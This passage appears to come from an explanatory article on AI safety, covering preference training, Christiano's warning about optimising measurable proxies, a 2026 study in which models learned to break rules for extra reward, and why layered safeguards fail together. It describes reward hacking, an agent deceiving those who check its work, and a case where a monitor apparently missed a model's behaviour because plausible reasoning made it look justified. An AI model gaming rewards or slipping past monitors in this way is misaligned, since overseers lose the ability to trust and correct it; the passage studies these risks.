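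On this view, preference training offers useful protection but needs other safeguards alongside it. The response to the Mythos 5 incident followed the same logic. Järviniemi and colleagues call it essential to build test environments in which a model could do no harm even if it tried, and to monitor what it does.

Paul Christiano, whose 2017 paper scaled up learning from human comparisons, warned in the essay *What Failure Looks Like* (2019) that training is good at achieving what people can measure, but the result can drift away from what they want. For example, a system might reduce reported crimes without reducing crime. More capable systems would be better at raising the measured score without helping anyone. Over-optimisation of a preference model is a mild case of this, and an agent that can deceive the people or programs checking its work would be a much more serious one.

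*Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026) offers some support for the worry. The researchers built tasks that a model could complete within the rules, but where breaking them earned more reward. Violations could become frequent even when such tasks were a minority of the training data, and they spread to new tasks. However, safe behaviour learned in training also carried over to new tasks and adapted when the model received wider permissions. Models can therefore learn a habit of gaming the reward, but better training can apparently teach them to follow the rules instead.

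Whether several imperfect safeguards are enough depends on whether they fail in the same cases. If preference training misses 10% of dangerous actions and an independent monitor misses 10% of those, only 1% get through. But if the plausible reasoning that leads a model to take those actions also gets them past the monitor, nearly all of the 10% get through. For example, in an earlier incident that Anthropic investigated, its monitoring system would probably not have flagged Mythos 5's behaviour, because the model's invalid reasoning made its actions look justified.
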